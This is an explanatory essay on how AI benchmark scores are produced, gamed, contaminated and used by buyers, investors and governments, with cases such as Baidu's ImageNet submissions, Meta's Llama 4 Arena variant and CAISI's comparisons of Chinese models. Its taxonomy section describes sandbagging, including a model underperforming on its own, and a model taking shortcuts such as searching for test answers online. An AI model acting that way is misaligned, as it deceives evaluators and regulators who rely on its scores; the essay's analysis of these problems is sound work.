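# Gaming, contamination and sandbagging: how AI developers respond to benchmarks when money and policy depend on the score

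## What is an AI benchmark, and what can go wrong with a score?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers, companies and governments use to compare AI models. The word comes from land surveyors, who cut a groove, the bench mark, to support a levelling rod and measured other elevations from it, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025). Benchmarks have steered AI research for decades. In 1987 a speech-to-text benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that the best AI of the day could not beat plain statistical methods, and the result helped bring on a long slump in funding. Interest came back in 2012, when a neural network far outscored its rivals on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying pictures. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes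 both events. Most prominent benchmarks today test language models, the systems behind chatbots.

### From a question to a rank

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides any benchmark into a phenomenon (the ability its makers want to measure), a task and a metric. It applies this division to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems from 2021. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the word problems, and the metric is an exact match with a stored answer. If a problem asked how many loaves a baker sells in a day, given 14 in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon, the stored answer would be 42.

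The question reaches the model through a harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and limits used to run a model on a benchmark. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, used the same program for every model on its Open LLM Leaderboard. On GSM8K, the prompt contained five solved problems before the one to answer. *Training on the Test Task* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) copied this set-up.

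The model then writes out its working and a number. A short piece of code extracts the number and compares it with 42. An answer with good working but a slip at the end scores nothing, and "forty-two" may also score nothing if the code wasn't written to recognise numbers spelled out as words. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% use exact matching for at least some of their questions. For longer answers, evaluators often have a second language model grade with a written rubric, and someone must then check its grades against human ones.

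The percentage is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. Evaluators can run each question once, average over several runs, or count a question as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds (pass@*k*). The last method gives the highest score. In *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to document which method they used. They should also document the reasoning effort setting and the company that serves the model, since different providers can run the same model with materially different capabilities. The percentage then goes on a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by benchmark score or by user votes.

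The choice of harness can change a score by more than the gap between two models. In 2023 Hugging Face looked into the scores of Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 14,042 college-level questions. Three harnesses had given the same model 48.8%, 63.7% and 63.6%, according to Future AGI's *What is an eval harness*. The harness that gave 48.8% compared the probabilities of whole answers, letter and text together. MMLU's original code compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, and the third harness had the model write out a letter.

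Running every model through one harness makes the scores comparable, but a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, whose score will then understate what it can do. Developers therefore have a good reason to tune the harness to their own model, but they can easily fool themselves by doing so. The International Network recommends tuning on one part of the questions and reporting results only on another, and counts failing to do this among the most common and consequential mistakes in this work.

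Benchmarks also become saturated, which means the top models score so close together, or so near the ceiling, that the benchmark no longer distinguishes them. For years, researchers tested new methods on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on it, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes, and researchers regard it as solved.

### Who chooses the training data

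Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the web. In post-training, the developer trains it on a smaller set of chosen material, such as example answers, human ratings and problems with checkable solutions, so that it follows instructions and does useful work.

In older benchmarks, the organisers supplied a training set and a separate test set. Competitors trained a model from scratch on the training set and reported its accuracy on the test set. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of AI competitions, describes this split as the foundation of traditional benchmarking. Since everyone trained on the same data, a higher score was evidence of a better method. Pre-training a language model costs far too much to repeat for each benchmark, so a language-model benchmark usually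 fixes only the test, and the developer decides what the model trains on.

Outsiders seldom learn what data a model was trained on. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) covers 30 language models. For 23 of them, the developers published results on public test sets without adequately reporting how much of the test appeared in the training data. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, written for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt compares the situation to an exam in which a weaker student may have crammed harder.

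Developers can tailor a model to a benchmark without training it on the test questions. Google and Meta chose the pre-training mixtures for their Gemma and Llama 3 models partly by testing which mixtures led to better benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task", a term that also covers other uses of knowledge about the test, such as adding question-and-answer material to pre-training. They regard it as acceptable or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the test questions, which everyone in the field condemns. Training on the test task still distorts comparisons between models that have had different amounts of it.

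### Chance

Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly, a score of 80%. Those 500 are a sample of all the questions of that kind that somebody might have written, and another sample would have produced a slightly different score. The standard error, which gives the typical size of this luck of the draw, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 0.018,

or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 76.5% to 83.5%.

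Now suppose a rival scores 81%. If each model had its own random sample of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points, and two equally able models would score at least a point apart around 70% of the time. Each model would have to answer some 12,800 questions for a one-point lead at this level to reach two standard errors. In practice, both models get the same questions and tend to fail on the same hard ones, which makes the comparison more precise. Say the rival is right on 25 questions that the first model gets wrong, and wrong on 20 that the first gets right. Its lead is five questions, with a standard error of about √45, or 6.7 questions, so the lead is still weak evidence that the rival is better.

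The sampling of questions adds uncertainty to a score only if the evaluator wants to know how a model would do on similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in the first and not in the second. Buyers and regulators presumably care about the second, since deployed models will answer questions outside the benchmark. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

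### Construct validity

Adding questions to a benchmark does not help if they test the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for psychological tests of qualities that no one can observe directly. It also applies to AI benchmarks, because no one can directly observe a quality like "reasoning" in a language model.

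Bean and colleagues ran the largest check of how benchmark builders deal with this. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences and selected the 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark. A team of 29 experts coded each paper for what its benchmark measured, how, and with what justification. Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon being measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

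*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) concludes from figures like these that many benchmarks are largely useless. That goes further than the review does. Bean and colleagues recorded what the papers reported, and a benchmark can be sound even if its paper doesn't defend it. They judge GSM8K to be generally valid for grade-school mathematics, although its makers did no error analysis and kept no held-out set (test questions that developers cannot train on). They doubt that a GSM8K score measures logical reasoning in general. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, some of which are commercially important, and it relied on a single primary reviewer for most papers.

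In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks measure different abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark do. Often they did not. This may only mean that models good at one tend to be good at the other, but even then a buyer learns less from high scores on both than the two labels suggest. Safety benchmarks that shared a label frequently disagreed with each other, and in one case the label looks plainly wrong. The accuracy score on BBQ, a test for social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

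### When the score becomes the goal

Two laws from the 1970s describe what tends to happen when people try to influence a result. Charles Goodhart gives the history of the first in *Goodhart's law* (2025), an entry in an encyclopedia of central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer the money supply to control inflation, and each country targeted the measure of money that had tracked incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the targeted measures had fared worst. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that an observed regularity in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. The version most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure",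 is a 1997 rewording by Marilyn Strathern that is blunter because it leaves out "tend to".

The American psychologist Donald Campbell arrived at the second law in the same decade while studying how governments evaluate social programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, private contractors in Texarkana taught disadvantaged children and were paid according to the children's gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to specific test items. They defended this by saying that raising scores on that test was the agreed goal.

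Neither law quantifies the damage to expect, and machine learning's record is better than either would suggest. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a small public set of images on which researchers competed for years. Yet its ranking of popular models largely agrees with ImageNet's, and ImageNet rankings carry over to other datasets, although the percentage scores do not. Hardt concludes that the old benchmarks were reliable for ranking models, but doubts that language-model rankings are as stable, because developers no longer train their models on the same data.

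### Error, contamination, gaming and sandbagging

Disputes over a suspicious score often run together four things that differ in their direction and in what they imply about the people involved.

| | What happens | Effect on the score | Does it require intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A bug, an ill-fitting prompt, a wrong answer key or an unlucky sample of questions | Up or down | No |
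| Contamination | The training data, or material the model can look up during the test, contains test questions or answers, exact or reworded | Usually up | No, though it may be deliberate |
| Gaming | Someone raises a score or rank without a matching gain in the ability | Up | Yes, though not an intent to deceive |
| Sandbagging | The developer arranges for the model to underperform, or the model does so itself | Down | Yes |

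The categories overlap. A developer who knowingly trains on test questions both contaminates the model and games the benchmark. A web crawler can also contaminate the model by collecting a forum thread that contains the answers, and Bean and colleagues expect this to happen even to developers who act in good faith. A model may also find a shortcut that its developer never planned, such as searching for the answers online during a test. An inflated score is therefore poor evidence of cheating unless someone shows what inflated it.

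Training on the test task is harder to classify. It counts as gaming to the extent that it raises the score more than the ability, and outsiders can rarely measure the difference. Campbell encountered the same problem in Texarkana. Almost everyone thought teaching the test items was scandalous, but people still disagreed about whether tutors could drill children on similar items from other tests.

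Low scores are also hard to interpret. Campbell had also heard rumours of school programmes that gave the first test in a way that kept marks down, so that later gains would look larger. An AI developer might likewise prefer a low score where a high one would bring restrictions. But a model can also score badly because a provider serves a compressed version of it, or because its safeguards lead it to refuse harmless questions. An investigator cannot identify the cause from the score alone. To call a low score sandbagging, they need evidence of purpose, such as a developer's instructions or the reasoning that the model wrote out during the test.

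## What do buyers, investors and governments decide with benchmark scores?

Developers gain from a high score only if other people act on it. Companies seem to expect people to do so, since they advertise their scores prominently. It is much harder to show that a score changed what a customer bought or an investor paid.

### Scores in advertising

In December 2023 Google's chief executive announced that a version of the company's Gemini model had scored 90.0% on MMLU. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) gives this as an example of how technology firms benchmark their models and "then brag about the results".

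Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, read the press release or blog post announcing each of the 139 models that 11 prominent developers released in 2025. Seven of the developers were from the US or Europe and four were from China. The developers highlighted at least one benchmark for 112 of the models, and the announcements named 231 different benchmarks in total.

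Most of the benchmarks (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of a single model. The most popular, AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most popular appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. Someone comparing two new models from their release announcements may therefore find hardly any tests in common.

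Developers also disagree about what the tests measure. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a coding benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning, and xAI switched from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence". Known errors don't seem to stop developers from citing a benchmark. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the year's mentions of that benchmark came after the report.

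Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices". Their figures fit this reading, but some of the fragmentation probably arises because the 139 models include generators of images, audio and video, whose makers have no reason to report a mathematics score. The study also leaves out model cards, the more technical documents in which developers often report further results. It can't show that a company ran a test and withheld a result it disliked, but it does show what companies think will impress the public. None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with bias or safety.

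### What buyers do with them

For *More than Marketing*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 potential users of benchmark scores in the United States in September 2024. Eight worked on products, eight in research and three in policy. The product group included software developers and a nurse.

All 19 used benchmarks to compare models, but they differed over how much a better score mattered. It could matter a great deal in academic research, where the leader of one AI team said that a paper whose method doesn't beat the benchmark "won't get published". People who worked on products and policy wanted to know whether a model was good enough for a particular job, which they couldn't learn from a ranking. An AI engineer gave the example of legal models that all score between 70% and 80%, where a firm has to decide whether to rely on them or wait until they reach 95% or 99%.

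Low scores influenced decisions more than high ones. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. Good results rarely settled a decision. One software developer had never seen anyone launch or hold back a product because of a benchmark.

Interviewees distrusted benchmarks mainly because the tests differed too much from the work. A doctoral student who studied medical AI had found that results on multiple-choice questions did not carry over to the clinic. Several interviewees had built their own tests, and a chief technology officer said that his company judged its models' output by hand because the differences that mattered were too subtle for an automatic score. Speech recognition was the exception, because its standard metric, the share of words a system gets wrong, is close to what users care about.

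Nineteen interviews can't show how common these habits are. Hardy and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and social media, nearly all the interviewees were men, and most built or studied models rather than signing purchasing contracts. People may also describe their decisions as more careful than they were. A firm that draws up a shortlist from a leaderboard and then runs its own trial will probably remember the trial better than the leaderboard. Even if buyers use scores only to draw up a shortlist, developers have a strong motive to get high scores, because a low one can keep a model from being tried.

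A commentary in Fortune (2025) argues that the most common public leaderboards often distract businesses, though it grants that some coding benchmarks are useful for a narrow range of applications. It recommends that companies test models on their own data in the setting where they will use them.

### Sales, prices and funding

No published study seems to isolate the effect of a benchmark score on a developer's sales, prices or funding. Such a study would be hard to do because better models tend to get both higher scores and more customers, so a correlation between the two would prove little. Researchers would need cases in which the score changed but the model did not, for instance because a benchmark's makers corrected their answer key.

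The few cases on record suggest that a high score is not enough to win users. In November 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. It outscored OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on seven of eight benchmarks, and CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. But a month after release, it had less than 5% as many downloads from Hugging Face as gpt-oss had at the same age. The comparison is rough because Kimi K2 Thinking is a far larger model that few people can run on their own machines, and download counts miss everyone who uses a model through a paid online service.

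Users can also like a model that scores poorly. In IBM's *AI’s new benchmark rule*, Anastasios Angelopoulos, a co-founder of a leaderboard that ranks models by user votes, recalls that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did not do well on many benchmarks "but people loved it". Angelopoulos has a commercial interest in the view that fixed benchmarks miss what users want, but the view may still be right.

Buyers can use scores to decide which models' prices to compare. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, CAISI (2026) used scores to choose an American model of similar ability and cost, GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro's price was more than twice GPT-5.4 mini's per word of input and about a quarter lower per word of output. On tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, and the difference across all seven ranged from 53% less to 41% more. If a developer had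 inflated its model's score, this kind of comparison would match the model with stronger rivals and make it look like a bargain.

There is even less evidence about investors. Hardy and colleagues interviewed only one venture capitalist, too few to generalize from. A high score could raise a company's value by convincing investors that the technology is good, or that customers and other investors will think so. The second would work even on an investor who distrusted the benchmark. Both effects are plausible, but no one appears to have measured either. Investors also see revenue, growth and the founders' track records, so a funding round that follows a record-high score is weak evidence that the score attracted the investment.

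### How far is China behind?

Governments use scores more openly. CAISI, part of NIST in the US Department of Commerce, published its first comparison of Chinese and American models on September 30, 2025. (Its name seems to have changed recently, since NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) calls it CAISSI.) According to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* (2025), CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The American models solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity.

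Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called CAISI's study a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" in NIST's announcement. In an online post that Tom's Hardware reproduced, he added that the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted." Tom's Hardware noted that CAISI had not tested DeepSeek's V3.2, though that model was almost certainly too new to be included.

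By May 2026 CAISI was expressing the American lead in months. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best US models, using a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*. The chance that the model solves the task is

*pᵢⱼ* = σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

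A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI estimated ability and difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of five domains. On its scale, 200 extra points roughly triple a model's odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the time a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

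In DeepSeek's own report, however, V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were then around two months old, on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. CAISI's results help to explain the disagreement.

| Benchmark | Domain | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 44% | 60% | 78% |
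| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics, where every model scored near the maximum. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report. The size of the lag therefore depends heavily on which tests are included.

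The questions in PortBench and this version of ARC-AGI-2 are also private, so a developer can't easily prepare a model for them. The gap could mean that DeepSeek had tuned V4 Pro to well-known tests, or only that it had reported the areas where the model was strong. To guard against the charge that it had also chosen benchmarks selectively, CAISI committed to its set before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, which makes a faulty installation of the model unlikely.

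There are other reasons to doubt CAISI's scores. CAISI ran its software and hacking tasks in a single agent program with a fixed budget of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and an agent program can suit one model better than another. It acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from part of the benchmark, and it had yet to publish a detailed description of PortBench, so outsiders couldn't check that test. CAISI also answers to a secretary who campaigns for American AI, which is a good reason for others to repeat the work, although an agency determined to discredit Chinese models would be unlikely to publicize V4 Pro's low cost.

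The "eight months" figure describes how long ago American companies had released a model at V4 Pro's level. People can easily misread it as a forecast of how long DeepSeek will need to reach the level of GPT-5.5. It also leaves out models that companies have built but not released.

The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 showed how quickly such claims can change. Four days later, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily reported the model's results in *Kimi K3 gets high evaluation scores* (2026). On the same day, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cited analysts who thought the model could narrow the gap with the US within "weeks". Before the end of that week, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, had published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2%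 overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models that the evaluators did not name, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The Decoder reported that the leading US models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 on none.

These reports don't contradict each other, since a model can do well on general tests and badly at hacking. Some users objected that a cap on tokens may have cut Kimi K3 off early, because it writes at great length before it acts. But a cap seems unlikely to explain the whole 44-point gap.

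The British institute, AISI, had run similar tests that month, but to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. Its two test cases were V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI found the gap had shrunk during the year. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models.) Nearly all the leading open-weight models at the time were Chinese, so officials could present much the same scores as a comparison of two countries or of two ways of releasing software. The first comparison could lead them to restrict trade with China, while the second raises the question of what people anywhere might do with a model they have downloaded.

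It is harder to show that a score has changed a policy. Lutnick credited President Trump's AI Action Plan for the first DeepSeek evaluation, so in that case the policy came before the score. Some laws give scores a firmer role. Branford and Kraft point to the European Union's AI Act, which requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity from high-risk systems before they go on the market. The Act doesn't say what level is required, so developers have to show good results without a fixed pass mark. Other rules put extra burdens on highly capable models, which gives developers a reason to score low.

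### Do public benchmarks favour rich laboratories?

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft argue that these rewards are self-reinforcing. The developer with the top score gets prestige, citations, downloads and public trust. Top scores increasingly require computing power, private data and large engineering teams, so wealthy companies win most of them. Their standing then helps them decide which benchmarks the field will take seriously next. Researchers elsewhere must work towards targets they did not choose, and when they find an improvement, the wealthy companies are best placed to turn it into a product.

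The paper takes its moral framework from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who described five "faces" of oppression. Branford and Kraft find four of them in benchmarking: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness and cultural imperialism, Young's term for a dominant group treating its own outlook as the norm. In their view, most researchers act reasonably, and the harm comes from the combined effect of their choices rather than from a plot. They still call the injustice avoidable, because the large companies could change the pattern and have not done so.

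Public benchmark scores can also help newcomers compete. Hardy and colleagues' history of the subject notes that the shared tasks IBM and DARPA set up in the 1980s lowered the barriers to entry in language processing. A newcomer with a good method could prove it on the same test as everyone else. *Evaluating the Frontier*, a blog post from the cloud-computing company Scaleway, makes the same claim for today's smaller laboratories. Without public scores, buyers would presumably rely more on brand names, and established companies have the best-known ones. Moonshot, a start-up, became widely discussed in Silicon Valley within days, partly because of its scores.

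But Moonshot could afford to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Its success shows that public comparison can help a rich newcomer compete with rich incumbents, but it doesn't help a university group that can't pay for training on anything like that scale. Branford and Kraft reject the argument that some research is simply expensive. They call it a self-fulfilling prophecy, because progress looks expensive when the field measures it with tests that reward scale.

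The catalogue of Baack and colleagues supports part of their argument. Of the people who wrote the benchmarks that developers highlighted in 2025, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published that year, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%. Developers reported their own models' scores on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. The catalogue fits less well with the idea that the whole field is tied to a few common targets, since most of the benchmarks had only one user. Large companies seem to be free to choose or create benchmarks that flatter their models, while an academic whose method doesn't beat the standard benchmark may struggle to publish.

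*The Benchmark Trap* offers no data on whether funding or market share became more concentrated as benchmarks became more important, and the rising cost of computing would favour rich companies in any case. Its argument is most convincing about work that the popular tests leave out. Most of these tests measure performance only in English. Good training data in a less common language costs money to collect and doesn't raise an English score, so a company that trains for the leaderboard has little reason to pay for it. Researchers who build systems for such languages can make real advances that don't show up in any prominent ranking.

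## How did companies raise their leaderboard rank without a better model?

In 2015 Baidu, the Chinese search company, reported an error rate of 4.58% on ImageNet's yearly image classification challenge, just ahead of the other leading systems, Google's at 4.8% and Microsoft's at 4.94% (The Register, 2015). That June, ImageNet (2015) announced that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to submit results to the test server at least 200 times between late November and mid-May. The limit of two submissions a week would have allowed about 48.

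The organisers said the extra attempts could help a team in two ways. The team could pick the best of many nearly identical systems and gain "a small but potentially significant advantage". It could also use the test data to choose its methods, when it should have used only the training and validation data. The organisers asked Baidu to stay out of the challenge for 12 months, and the team apologised for "this mistake". Ten years later, both advantages came up again in a dispute over Chatbot Arena, where no rule forbade the extra attempts.

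### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its operators called themselves LMArena in 2025 and now use the name Arena. A visitor types any question, reads answers from two models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). Because visitors keep writing new questions, developers can't simply memorise the test. Visitors had submitted more than 10 million comparisons by June 2026 (Constantin, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, 2026).

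A plain percentage of wins would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 that also serves to rate players in sports and online games. Each model *i* has a strength π*ᵢ* greater than zero, and the chance that it beats model *j* is

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*).

A model with twice its opponent's strength should win two votes out of three. If A is twice as strong as B, and B is twice as strong as C, then A is four times as strong as C and should win 80% of votes against it, even if voters have never compared the two. Arena's software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, then converts them to a scale that resembles chess ratings, a step Arena calls "purely cosmetic". By the chess convention, a model with a lead of *D* points has a 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) chance of winning, so a 100-point lead wins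 about 64% of votes and a 10-point lead about 51.4%. A 10-point lead can move a model up several places on the leaderboard, even though voters would hardly notice the difference.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Maverick, the mid-size model in its Llama 4 family, on April 5, 2025. Its press release highlighted Maverick's Arena score of 1417, which put the model second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Researchers then noticed in the fine print that Meta had entered an "experimental chat version", "optimized for conversationality", and had released a different version to the public. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) gives this account and adds that Meta hadn't explicitly broken the leaderboard's rules.

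LMArena responded within days by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's battles. It said in a statement that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer (reproduced in Willison, 2025). It promised to tighten its policies and test the public version.

In the published battles, the experimental model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). It fell from second place to fifth under "style control", a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting. By April 12, the public version ranked 32nd.

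The fall from 2nd to 32nd looks worse than it was, because many models had nearly the same score. The Decoder also noted that this ranking placed some older models above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so 32nd place didn't necessarily mean a poor model. Style control explains only part of the difference between the released model and the experimental one, which nobody could download. Voters may have liked the experimental model's tone, which style control might not capture, or found its answers more helpful.

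A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that developers could now customise the public version themselves. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test sets, and blamed the model's uneven quality on services that were still setting it up. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher who had been impressed by the second-place ranking, told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless" to him.

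In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit". The Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "really upset" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

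LeCun was a senior insider, but he said he had almost no part in Meta's language models after the first Llama. He was also leaving to start a company that would compete with that kind of model. His remark supports the charge of selective disclosure (running several models, settings or benchmarks and publishing only the favourable results), but it is not evidence that Meta trained on test questions.

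### "The Leaderboard Illusion" and the reply

The experimental Maverick was one of many variants Meta had tested on the leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025, and concluded that the leaderboard's practices favoured a few large companies.

Many of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after one of those models seemed to appear in too few battles. They disclose both facts. LMArena had its reputation to defend and announced its first venture funding in May 2025. It answered the paper claim by claim in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

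A company could test several variants of a model privately on the leaderboard, see how each scored, and release only the best. The public never saw the other scores. Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and identified who had made the anonymous models in them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for image-reading models, for a total of 43. The paper describes private testing as an unstated policy that benefited preferred providers.

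LMArena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any provider could test as many variants as its system could handle. Since January it had tested nine for Cohere itself, counting image-reading models, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone could test multiple variants, so a small laboratory could evidently have read the earlier policy without learning this. We can't tell from the count of variants whether academic groups were unaware of the option or had fewer models to test.

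A company that runs its own model for the leaderboard receives the questions visitors ask that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. On some days, a single model from either company took part in 34% of battles, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. LMArena responded that it showed the best models more often, regardless of who made them, to give visitors a better experience.

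LMArena also objected that the paper put open models' share of the data at only 8.8%, while LMArena's own statistics put it at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the two sides counted different models. The paper's May 2025 version attributes 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and a further 29.7% to open-weight models such as Llama, for a total of 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

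A large sample of one month's questions could help a developer prepare for the next month's test, because visitors repeat some questions. In Cohere's share of the traffic, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025.

**Training on Arena data.** Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data could help by training three copies of a small Cohere model with the same budget, changing only the share of Arena conversations in the training mix. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from visitors to the leaderboard. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

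| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell slightly. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed benchmark judged by a language model, with no human votes, so the experiment is not reliable evidence of gains on the leaderboard itself. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the leaderboard's.

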